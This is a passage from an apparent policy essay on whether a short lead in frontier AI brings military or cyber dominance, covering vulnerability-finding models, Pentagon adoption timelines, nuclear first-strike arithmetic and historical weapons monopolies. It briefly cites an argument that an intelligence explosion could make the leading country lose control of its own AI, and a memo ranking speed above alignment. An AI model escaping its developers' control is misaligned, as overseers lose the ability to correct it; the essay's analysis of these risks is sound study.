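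For the same reason, a few months' lead in cyber is better suited to spying than to coercion. A government that wants concessions has to convince its rival that it can do damage, and any convincing demonstration helps the rival find the weakness. The United States would also have to win those concessions before the rival repaired its systems or found its own ways into American ones. *Before parity* advises the United States not to rush to exploit an advantage that is likely to be temporary.

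### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

In ChinAI, Ding concedes that Anthropic's warning about a Chinese lab building such a model first has "some validity", but he makes several objections.

China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the government, but a study Ding cites found them unclear. The rules don't specify which companies they cover or how serious a flaw must be to require reporting, and the responsible ministry may be unable to handle the volume of reports. Chinese researchers also still help disclose vulnerabilities.

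A spy agency that can use the model itself doesn't need a law requiring companies to report software flaws. The NSA reportedly got help from Anthropic's engineers without such a law, and a Chinese laboratory would find it harder to refuse its government. The large number of flaws doesn't protect anyone much either, because defenders have to deal with thousands while an attacker can pick the few that open the networks it wants.

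Ding also observes that Mozilla's work with Mythos showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already relatively hardened. This is less reassuring about a small water company than about Firefox, which has a professional security team. The tests of AI attackers are also inconclusive, since UK AISI warns that success on its simulated networks doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended one.

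His broadest objection is that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. One of the papers he cites, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), argues that growing investment in finding software flaws favours attackers at first and defenders later. A simple calculation shows why. Let a program have *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds a share *a* and the defender a share *d*, independently of each other. If the defender's fixes reach users for a share *f* of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with

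usable flaws = *N* × *a* × (1 − *f* × *d*)

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. A side with a weak model finds 10 percent of them, and a side with a strong model finds 90 percent. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Who has the strong model | Usable flaws if users get every fix | If they get half the fixes | If they get a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
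| Defender only | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Attacker only | 81 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Both sides | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |

As Anthropic says, it matters enormously which side has the model while only one does. Once both have it, almost everything depends on how many fixes reach users. If users get every fix, the attacker is no better off than before, which supports Ding. If they get half or fewer, better models help the attacker, however good the models become. If they get a tenth, which is close to the share of reported flaws that VulnCheck found fixed, the defender's head start achieves almost nothing. The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because two similar models would tend to find the same flaws, and the defender would then remove more of those the attacker knows about. But a single flaw may be enough to enter a network.

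Anthropic's scenario also requires China to have been far ahead instead of far behind. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos within weeks, so a Chinese laboratory that had beaten Anthropic by a few days would have had the capability to itself only briefly. To match the United States' lead of seven or eight months, China would have needed such a model by about July 2025, some 15 months before K3.1 Pro came out. But a state that kept its model secret might need only a few weeks to enter many poorly defended networks, and their owners might not find the intruder for years.

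## How long an armed force takes to turn a better model into an advantage

Hackers benefit quickly from a better model because both their tools and their targets are software. Most military work also depends on people, procedures and machines. Anthropic nevertheless argues that when a new model can aim weapons by itself or coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controls it "can put it onto the field in weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. In recent American experience, some changes took days and others took years.

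### From release to use

Before soldiers can use a new model, their government has to buy it, clear it for sensitive data, test it and connect it to the databases or weapons it will work with. The soldiers then have to learn to use it, and their commanders have to change how units operate. If the model is meant for a new kind of drone, factories also have to build the drone.

To speed up the early steps, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in a January memo to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

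Adding a new supplier has taken much longer than 30 days. In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a chat service for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The plan to add ChatGPT was public by 9 February 2026. In June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, nearly seven months after the plan became public (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026) mentions "months of security testing" in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, and the approval covers only unclassified work. A new version from an approved supplier should take less time, so the 30-day target may still be realistic for updates.

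Staff took up the service quickly, and by September it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). But they may not get much out of it. One official said that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but such restrictions could easily set an armed force back more than using models a few months out of date would.

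Replacing a model already in service is also slow. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Around the time the war began, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026). The full switch took more than six months, although the most important targeting and planning system changed over earlier.

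In the dispute, the American armed forces also cut themselves off from one of the country's best models. Estimates of the military lag should therefore compare the best models that each side's forces can use.

### What can change in days

The fastest documented case comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. When the war with Iran began, the command seated data scientists beside the officers in its operations centre. The data scientists built about 33 tools in two weeks and had to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One tool searched incoming diplomatic cables for those that affected bases or flight routes. Another summarised the past day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people several hours.

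They could work this fast because they already had the data and a secure place to build. The tools ran on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining military data. The platform grew out of a Pentagon project that began nearly a decade earlier.

Weapons are harder to update than office software. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors, and an enemy would try to cut the connection. In his Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer estimates that frontier abilities take up to 12 months to reach consumer-grade hardware. A drone that must work without a connection may therefore carry a model about a year behind the frontier.

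People and organisations take longer still to change. The US Army trains some officers in AI through a four-year programme of graduate study and technical work. They do worse in promotions than the rest of the army because they have missed the postings that usually lead to higher rank. Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and two months later officials were still setting deadlines for defining it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

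| Change | What the armed force has to alter | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New tool on a platform already in service | Software | 1 day for a first version |
| New supplier for unclassified office work | Security approvals | Nearly 7 months |
| Different model behind classified tools | Contracts, tests and software | More than 6 months for 90 percent of the work |
| Frontier ability on a device without a connection | The model or the device's chips | Up to 12 months before the model fits |
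| Shared platform for military data | Databases, approvals and working habits | Nearly a decade |

The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Slow absorption alone doesn't prove this, because an equally slow rival would still be three to six months behind.

### China and Ukraine

China publishes little about how long its military programmes take. Anthropic points out that the Chinese armed forces are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking, but the purchases don't show that the swarms work yet. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who thinks China's policy of "military-civil fusion" helps commercial technology reach the armed forces quickly. Ding disagrees. He has measured how efficiently each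 country's armed forces and civilian industry share technology, facilities and staff, and finds China well behind the United States. It is therefore unclear which country can turn a better model into a military advantage faster, and Anthropic's figure of "weeks" for China is an assumption.

According to Ding, Anthropic cites as evidence a discussion of how the war in Ukraine has cut the cycle of developing, testing and evaluating weapons to weeks. He answers that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones, and that many problems remain before armed forces can use AI drones on a large scale.

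Both could be right about Ukraine. Its forces already have drones, trained pilots and workshops, and under Russian jamming they quickly find out which changes work. Putting new software on a drone there is much like building another tool on Maven. A country at peace that wants its first drone swarm has to build most of this from scratch.

Anthropic's three examples would therefore take different lengths of time. Its engineers showed with Mythos that a model can find software vulnerabilities within weeks. A force whose targeting software already accepts new models might gain autonomous targeting almost as fast. A force can gain swarm coordination within weeks only if it already has the swarm.

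### How armed forces adopted electricity

Ding's main evidence is *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of military electrification that he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They asked how general-purpose technologies change the balance of military power. For each of several kinds of electrical equipment, they recorded when armed forces first had it, first used it in war and adopted it widely. Their sources were trade journals, the writings of officers such as the American naval inventor B. A. Fiske, and later histories.

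Their dates for radio show how long this took:

| Stage | Navies | Air forces |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 1888 |
| First military equipment | 1900, in the British fleet | 1916–18 |
| First use in war | 1904–05 | First World War, with poor results |
| Widespread adoption | 1914, in the Royal Navy | 1938, in Germany |

Adoption became widespread in navies 26 years after the discovery and in air forces 50 years after it. Ding and Dafoe's dates for electrically fired guns are less convincing, because the British navy introduced these guns in the early 1870s, more than a decade before the 1886 motor that the study lists as the invention behind them.

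Much of the delay came from organisations rather than equipment. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw having to take orders by radio from people on land as a threat to their authority at sea.

Electricity mattered to armed forces mainly in communication, searchlights, the control of guns, and factories. Observers at the time had expected it to produce death rays and machines that could kill whole armies. Even Fiske, who championed electricity in the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, which made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity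 for much of this growth, though wartime spending must also have contributed a lot.

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia in electricity and submarines to check whether a country's general level of development explained the results. Russia had few electrical companies and engineers, and its army went to war in 1914 with very poor communications. The Germans could read its marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners at the Battle of Tannenberg. Yet some of Russia's submarines were as good as any in the world. Ding and Dafoe infer that a narrow technology needs only a small group of specialists, while a general-purpose one needs engineers throughout the economy. The comparison is only suggestive, because Russia's submarines also suffered when the war cut off supplies of German engines.

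If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the machine-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it will transform armed forces by about the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe caution that they studied only one case and that countries may now adopt new technologies faster.

Ding and Dafoe's study doesn't directly refute Anthropic, because Anthropic is timing the first use of one new capability and the study is timing a change in the fighting power of a whole armed force. But their history gives little support for "weeks" even for first use. Submarines are their example of fast adoption, and the leading navies took about 13 years to build substantial fleets after the first modern submarine appeared in 1900.

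Transportation Command's new tools took days, however, and they handled messages and cargo, the areas where Ding expects AI to matter most. A language model can often run on computers that an armed force already has or can rent, whereas electricity needed generators, wires and new machines on every ship. "Decades" is therefore probably too long an estimate for planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, but "weeks" is too short for anything that requires new hardware or a new way of fighting.

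### A fast programme and a slow one

The table uses the exclusive-period formula to show how these conversion times affect a six-month lag. The fast programme puts a new model into office and planning software. Its American figures are Hegseth's 30-day target and the seven months the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT. The slow programme builds a data platform like Maven, which takes nine years. The Chinese figures are assumptions.

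| Programme | American conversion time | Chinese conversion time | American exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software, both meet the target | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| Office software, only China meets it | 7 months | 1 month | None; both finish together |
| Data platform, equal speed | 108 months | 108 months | 6 months |
| Data platform, China 10 percent faster | 108 months | 97 months | None; China is first by 5 months |
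| Data platform, China 10 percent slower | 108 months | 119 months | 17 months |

In the fast programme, seven months of testing and paperwork can use up the whole six-month lead. The slow programme takes nine years, so a 10 percent difference in how quickly the two organisations work amounts to about 11 months, almost twice the lead. Nobody can predict the length of a nine-year programme to within 10 percent, so nobody can tell from a six-month lead in models which country will finish first.

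Nine years overstates how long Maven took, since American forces used parts of it much earlier. Maven also began before today's language models existed. Once the platform was working, the Pentagon could connect Claude to it and later replace Claude with other models. A country that has already done this slow work can benefit from each new model within weeks or months, so a lead in models is worth more to it than to a country that is still organising its data.

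### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to provide far more than better logistics. Amadori and colleagues list the technologies these believers expect, including defences against nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, huge drone swarms and new weapons of mass destruction. They quote Aschenbrenner, who thinks the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

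An attacker would have to destroy, block or paralyse nearly every nuclear weapon the rival could fire back. Better AI could help with each of these tasks, but the attacker would still face physical obstacles.

| Task | How AI could help | What the attacker must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find missile submarines | Pick faint signals out of noise | Spread sensors through the oceans and keep weapons within reach |
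| Find mobile missiles | Analyse images in seconds | Watch large areas continuously, despite clouds, tunnels and decoys |
| Shoot down surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys | Build and position thousands of interceptors |
| Disable command systems | Find software flaws | Get into isolated networks and defeat backups |
| Use a new kind of weapon | Design it | Test it, build factories and produce enough of it |

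Because targets can move after they are found, an attacker must track them continuously or have weapons much closer to them, and the rival may notice either. A day after the attacker loses track of it, a submarine moving at a slow 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. A missile launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can get 20 kilometres away in the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

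Missile defence is mainly a manufacturing problem. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Even at 1,000 interceptors per missile, defending against a rival with 60 missiles would take 60,000. The attacker would need an industrial boom before it had this defence.

Disabling command systems is the only task on the list that might take weeks instead of years, because it relies mostly on software. But a rival can arrange for its weapons to remain usable after it loses its leaders. British missile submarines, for example, carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.

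A simple calculation shows how reliable the whole operation would have to be. Suppose the rival has 60 launchers with one warhead each, and every launcher and warhead succeeds or fails independently. If a share *s* of the launchers survives the first strike and a share *m* of their warheads gets past the defences, then

chance that no warhead arrives = (1 − *s* × *m*)^60

| Launchers destroyed first | No missile defence | Defence stops 90% of warheads | Defence stops 99% of warheads |
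|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 99% | 55% | 94% | 99.4% |

An attacker with no defences would still have a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city even if it could destroy 99 percent of the launchers. The other columns give the dominance doctrine some support, because two imperfect systems together do much better than either alone, so AI would not have to make any single technology perfect.

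But failures wouldn't be independent in practice. If the attacker had overlooked one tunnel complex, or if its defences confused one type of decoy with real warheads, many weapons would get through together. A single missed submarine could carry a dozen missiles. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation to find such mistakes, and even a 6 percent chance of nuclear retaliation would deter most governments.

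### Whether much better AI changes the answer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to AGI would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, the leader needs a very wide capability gap to dominate its rival.

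They think such a gap is hard to reach, partly because followers can catch up quickly and steal models. On a five-level security scale, the large AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, which AI can't quickly provide while robotics remains comparatively slow.

An intelligence explosion might overcome these obstacles by widening the gap very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, which would leave the leader with no advantage to use. They acknowledge that none of these arguments is conclusive.

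The best counterargument is that much better AI could also shorten the slow steps. A laboratory with superhuman AI engineers might design weapons in days, simulate most of the tests and run factories with robots. Electricity is a partial precedent. In Ding and Dafoe's history, it changed warfare partly by changing what factories could produce.

The size of this effect depends on the slowest step. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: three for design, three for testing and four for production. If AI made design instantaneous but changed nothing else, the weapon would still take seven years. If AI made every step ten times as fast, it would take one year.

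However, a rival six months behind could soon speed up its own programme in the same way, so faster conversion would make the leader the only one with the weapon sooner, but not for longer. China might even finish first if its larger manufacturing base let it build the weapon in less than half the leader's time. The leader would have the weapon to itself for longer only if it could also slow the rival down, or if its own models improved so fast that the rival's lagging models took much longer to do the same work.

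Organisations may also struggle to keep up. Ding cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. An armed force would have to make similar changes with far more people and weapons that can kill its own soldiers. But this concern weakens as AI improves, because a better model would make fewer mistakes for people to fix.

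A six-month lead could therefore defeat nuclear deterrence only if AI sped up factories and field tests as well as research. The leader would also have to prepare the attack before the rival noticed and responded.

### What the rival can do first

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has strong reasons to act while the deterrent still works. It could hack the leader's laboratories, sabotage their power supplies or bomb their data centres. It could also threaten these attacks unless the leader stopped.

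In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose basing stability on such threats. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each great power would be ready to disable any project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and using physical attacks only as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

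Sabotage could in principle eliminate a short lead. If China needs about eight months to catch up, it could draw level by halting all American frontier work for that long. But stopping one company would achieve little, because OpenAI was only weeks behind Anthropic when Mythos appeared. China would have to disable several companies at once, which would be hard to do covertly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study and could buy time to make AI safer. Their first main criticism is that it would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Attacks on large data centres wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from making better chips, so developers could eventually build dangerous systems without large data centres. Their second is that deterrence could lead to war. AI companies might use their own models to fix so many security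 flaws that cyberattacks no longer worked, leaving only physical attacks.

The rival would also struggle to judge when to attack, because on Gan's curve most of the capability gap opens in the last few months of the acceleration. It would see little evidence of a decisive lead until shortly before the leader gained one, especially if the leader kept its best models secret. It could attack early, perhaps starting a war over a danger that would never have materialised, or wait and risk being too late. Its threats are also more believable early on, because the leader is less likely to retaliate against a country whose nuclear weapons it can't yet stop.

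## What earlier leads in weapons technology were worth

A country that leads in weapons technology and fears its rival will act first can use its advantage while it lasts. The United States had to decide whether to do so from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The table compares that monopoly with three other leads. It dates the bombs from their first tests and the ships and aircraft from their entry into service.

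| Weapon | Length of the lead | How the rival closed it | What the leader gained | Why it gained no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, Britain over Germany | 2 years 10 months (1906–09) | Its own shipyards | A head start in a building race | Its older battleships lost much of their value |
| Atomic bomb, United States over Soviet Union | 4 years 1 month (1945–49) | A crash programme and spies | A weapon against Japan, then some protection for Western Europe | It had few bombs and would not start a war |
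| Hydrogen bomb, United States over Soviet Union | 3 years (1952–55) | Its own research | Far more explosive power | The rival already had atomic bombs |
| Stealth aircraft, United States over China | 34 years (1983–2017) | Decades of investment, and espionage | Air attacks on weaker states with few losses | The aircraft were expensive and not invulnerable |

### The atomic monopoly, year by year

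The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Building an arsenal took much longer. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile did not reach 123 until 1949 or 466 until 1952.

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are estimates listed in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

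| Year | American bombs | Their total yield (megatons) | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |

The United States could have done less in a war than the early numbers suggest. In April 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. A B-29 bomber could carry only one atomic bomb, and in early 1948 only about 30 B-29s had been modified to do so. By mid-1950 more than 250 aircraft could carry atomic bombs. The B-29s also needed bases near the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the first American war plan, from 1946, relied on airfields in Britain, Egypt and India.

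The time needed to turn a first test into an arsenal therefore mattered as much as the date of the test. Suppose a serious atomic offensive needed 70 bombs, one for each city in a 1949 American study. If stockpiles grew steadily between the dates in the table, the United States had 70 bombs in early 1949 and the Soviet Union in early 1953. The United States was still the only country with enough bombs for about four years, but that period began only about six months before its monopoly on the bomb ended.

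In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, even though only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic weapons. The Western allies supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly didn't deter Stalin from starting the crisis. It may have made him more cautious afterwards, since his forces didn't shoot down the transport planes, but he had other good reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

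### How spies helped to end it

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied it for their first test, in August 1949, and tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951. This suggests that copying saved them at most about two years, and historians usually estimate one or two.

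Spies couldn't supply uranium or reactors, so the Soviet Union had to find ore, much of it in Eastern Europe, and build an industry to turn it into plutonium. It still did so faster than the United States expected. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

### Why Truman refused preventive war

Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence. The board wanted the armed forces ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman and bracketed these passages so that he would consider them carefully. Gentile notes that the Chiefs did nothing to discredit the proposal.

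Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Two of the best-known public appeals for such a war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, then recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

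Many Americans believed that their country should never attack first, and it was unclear which Soviet action would justify an attack. There were also military doubts. The Harmon Report, an official study of May 1949, estimated that bombing seventy cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might unite people behind their government. According to the historian David Holloway, the Joint Chiefs' emergency war plan assumed that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun large parts of Western Europe.

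### Whether the United States wasted its lead

Graylin cites the four-year US nuclear monopoly as evidence that technological leads don't bring lasting dominance. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. The obvious reply is that the United States chose not to use its advantage, and that a more ruthless leader would have gained much more.

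The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, enough to kill a great many people but not to defeat the Soviet Union. Its decision not to attack during most of its nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence of restraint. The best evidence comes from 1950 and 1951, just after the monopoly ended, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had between 5 and 25. Truman still did not attack the Soviet Union, even though American forces were fighting in Korea.

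That restraint depended heavily on Truman, and a different president might have listened to the military planners. Gentile argues that planners in the 1940s were mainly thinking about how to win a war, and that Truman's memoirs project later ideas about deterrence onto that period.

Graylin argues that even an American lead in superintelligence could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States used the untested system in an all-out first strike. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had none until 1949. The United States would therefore have less time today than it had under Truman, and a more dangerous opponent.

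### The hydrogen bomb

In November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The device weighed more than 70 tonnes, too heavy for any bomber to carry. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. The United States first dropped one in a test in May 1956, although it had stockpiled deliverable ones since 1954. The American lead was three years if measured to the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, or nine months if measured to the smaller 1953 bomb. The United States had no lead in test-dropping a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

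The lead greatly increased American firepower. The number of American warheads doubled between 1953 and 1955, but their total yield rose fortyfold, from 73 to 2,880 megatons. But CNDP estimates that the Soviet Union had about 200 warheads by then. The United States could already destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs, and the larger bombs did not protect its own cities or those of its allies. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every such advance and that the United States could never take advantage of its superiority.

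### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships carried four, and its steam turbines made it faster. It was so much better that it devalued every older battleship, and Britain owned the most of these.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that Britain's introduction of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 helped Germany to gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany was a newer naval power and had less of an old fleet to rebuild or abandon. Germany completed its first comparable battleship in October 1909.

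Japan and the United States had already thought of an all-big-gun battleship, as The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes, so Britain could not have protected its old fleet by waiting. Being first gave Britain a head start, but it stayed ahead by building more ships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 28 battleships of the new type to Germany's 16. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, work it finished only in 1914.

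### Stealth aircraft

The shape and coating of a stealth aircraft make it hard to see on radar. America's F-117 attack aircraft, which had the radar signature of a golf ball, entered service in 1983 and bombed Baghdad in 1991 without loss. The F-22 fighter followed in 2005. It had the radar signature of a marble and could fly at supersonic speed for long periods. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117 and 12 years after the F-22.

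This long lead let the United States attack weaker countries at little risk to its pilots, though those countries could sometimes counter it. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with an old Soviet missile system. Stealth was also expensive. The US Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and ended up with 21, according to Norris.

### Two theories of why leads last

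Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required relatively little reorganisation. In Horowitz's view, they widened the gap between the great powers and everyone else. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, but it could concentrate its resources on the bomb.

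*The Diffusion of Military Power* describes how most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against aircraft carriers instead of acquiring their own, because carriers required both money and reorganisation. The inventor can also lose its lead if it doesn't reorganise. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields that could attack on their own.

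The defence researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* that weapons have become so complex and difficult to make that rising powers can no longer copy them quickly, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. They compare Germany's quick imitation of Dreadnought with China's slow imitation of American stealth fighters.

Much of the necessary skill is tacit: engineers learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, an interview by Gady (2019), lists tiny errors that can ruin an aircraft, such as impurities in a turbine blade or the wrong water for rinsing a weld. Stolen drawings may not mention these details. China had worked on jet engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most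 advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Robert Farley, who writes about military technology, objects that Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth required new research. The Gillis reply in The Diplomat that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used components that were just emerging, while the F-22 built on the F-117. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley also points to export controls. Governments impose them because weapons would otherwise be too easy to copy, so some of the long American lead may have come from these controls rather than from the weapons' complexity.

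Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal, while China in the 1990s was far poorer and less advanced than the United States, so China would probably have taken longer to catch up than Germany did even if fighters were no harder to copy than battleships. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and equipped them with Chinese engines. The Gillis always allowed that a country might catch up with enough time and effort, and 12 years would still be a long lead in AI.

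### Which of these conditions AI shares

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, but a shortage of them is less of a barrier. A country can't build a bomb without a minimum amount of plutonium, but it can still train a model with a seventh of the leader's computing power, though the model will be weaker or come later. Chips are also on general sale, and Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that governments can't intercept them as they can nuclear material.

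**Tacit know-how.** The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted by the Gillis in War on the Rocks, wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Training a frontier model takes experience, but Chinese laboratories were only five to six months behind in mid-2026, so they must already have most of the skills they need. Know-how may protect a lead better in using AI than in training it. Dotterrer thinks the skill of adapting a general model to a particular military problem spreads much less easily than research ideas do.

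AI differs most from stealth aircraft in how easily the finished product can be copied. Someone who steals the drawings of an F-22 still has to build the aircraft, while a stolen AI model is ready to run. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expects software to spread faster than hardware, and technologies with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military ones. The United States never exported the F-22, but American companies sell access to many of their best models, which lets rivals study and distil them.

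Horowitz also considered a future in which the computing power for advanced AI became too expensive for all but the richest countries and companies. Frontier training has moved in that direction. The cost may keep most countries from competing, but it has not excluded China.

A frontier AI model can lose its lead within months, whereas an atomic bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city and the F-22 is still in front-line service. This makes a stolen model less valuable, because the thief soon has to steal or build another. The leader also has to keep renewing its advantage, as Britain did after Dreadnought, and put each new model into service quickly. Graylin cites reports that the American armed forces planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If so, that model was further behind the frontier than China's best models were.

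## Why wide use of AI may matter more than the best model

A country gains little from having the newest model if its soldiers, officials and companies use older ones or none. Jeffrey Ding thinks the country that pulled ahead in each industrial revolution was the one that used the new technology most widely, even when another country led in science or in the most glamorous new industry.

### From an invention to national power

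Ding's theory, developed in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and come to be used in most sectors of the economy. Such a technology does little for a country at first. Electric motors, for example, require wiring, redesigned machines, a new factory layout and people who can maintain them, and each industry has to work these out for itself, which takes decades.

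Some countries spread a new technology through their industries faster than others, and Ding attributes the difference mainly to skills. A country adapts the technology to more industries if it has many competent engineers, and institutions that train them and agree on common standards. Its productivity then grows a little faster than its rivals' for a generation or more, until it has the strongest economy and can pay for the strongest armed forces.

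Ding argued against an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating one new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits before others catch up. In that theory, the first few years matter most. People who want the United States to dominate frontier models before China catches up reason in much the same way.

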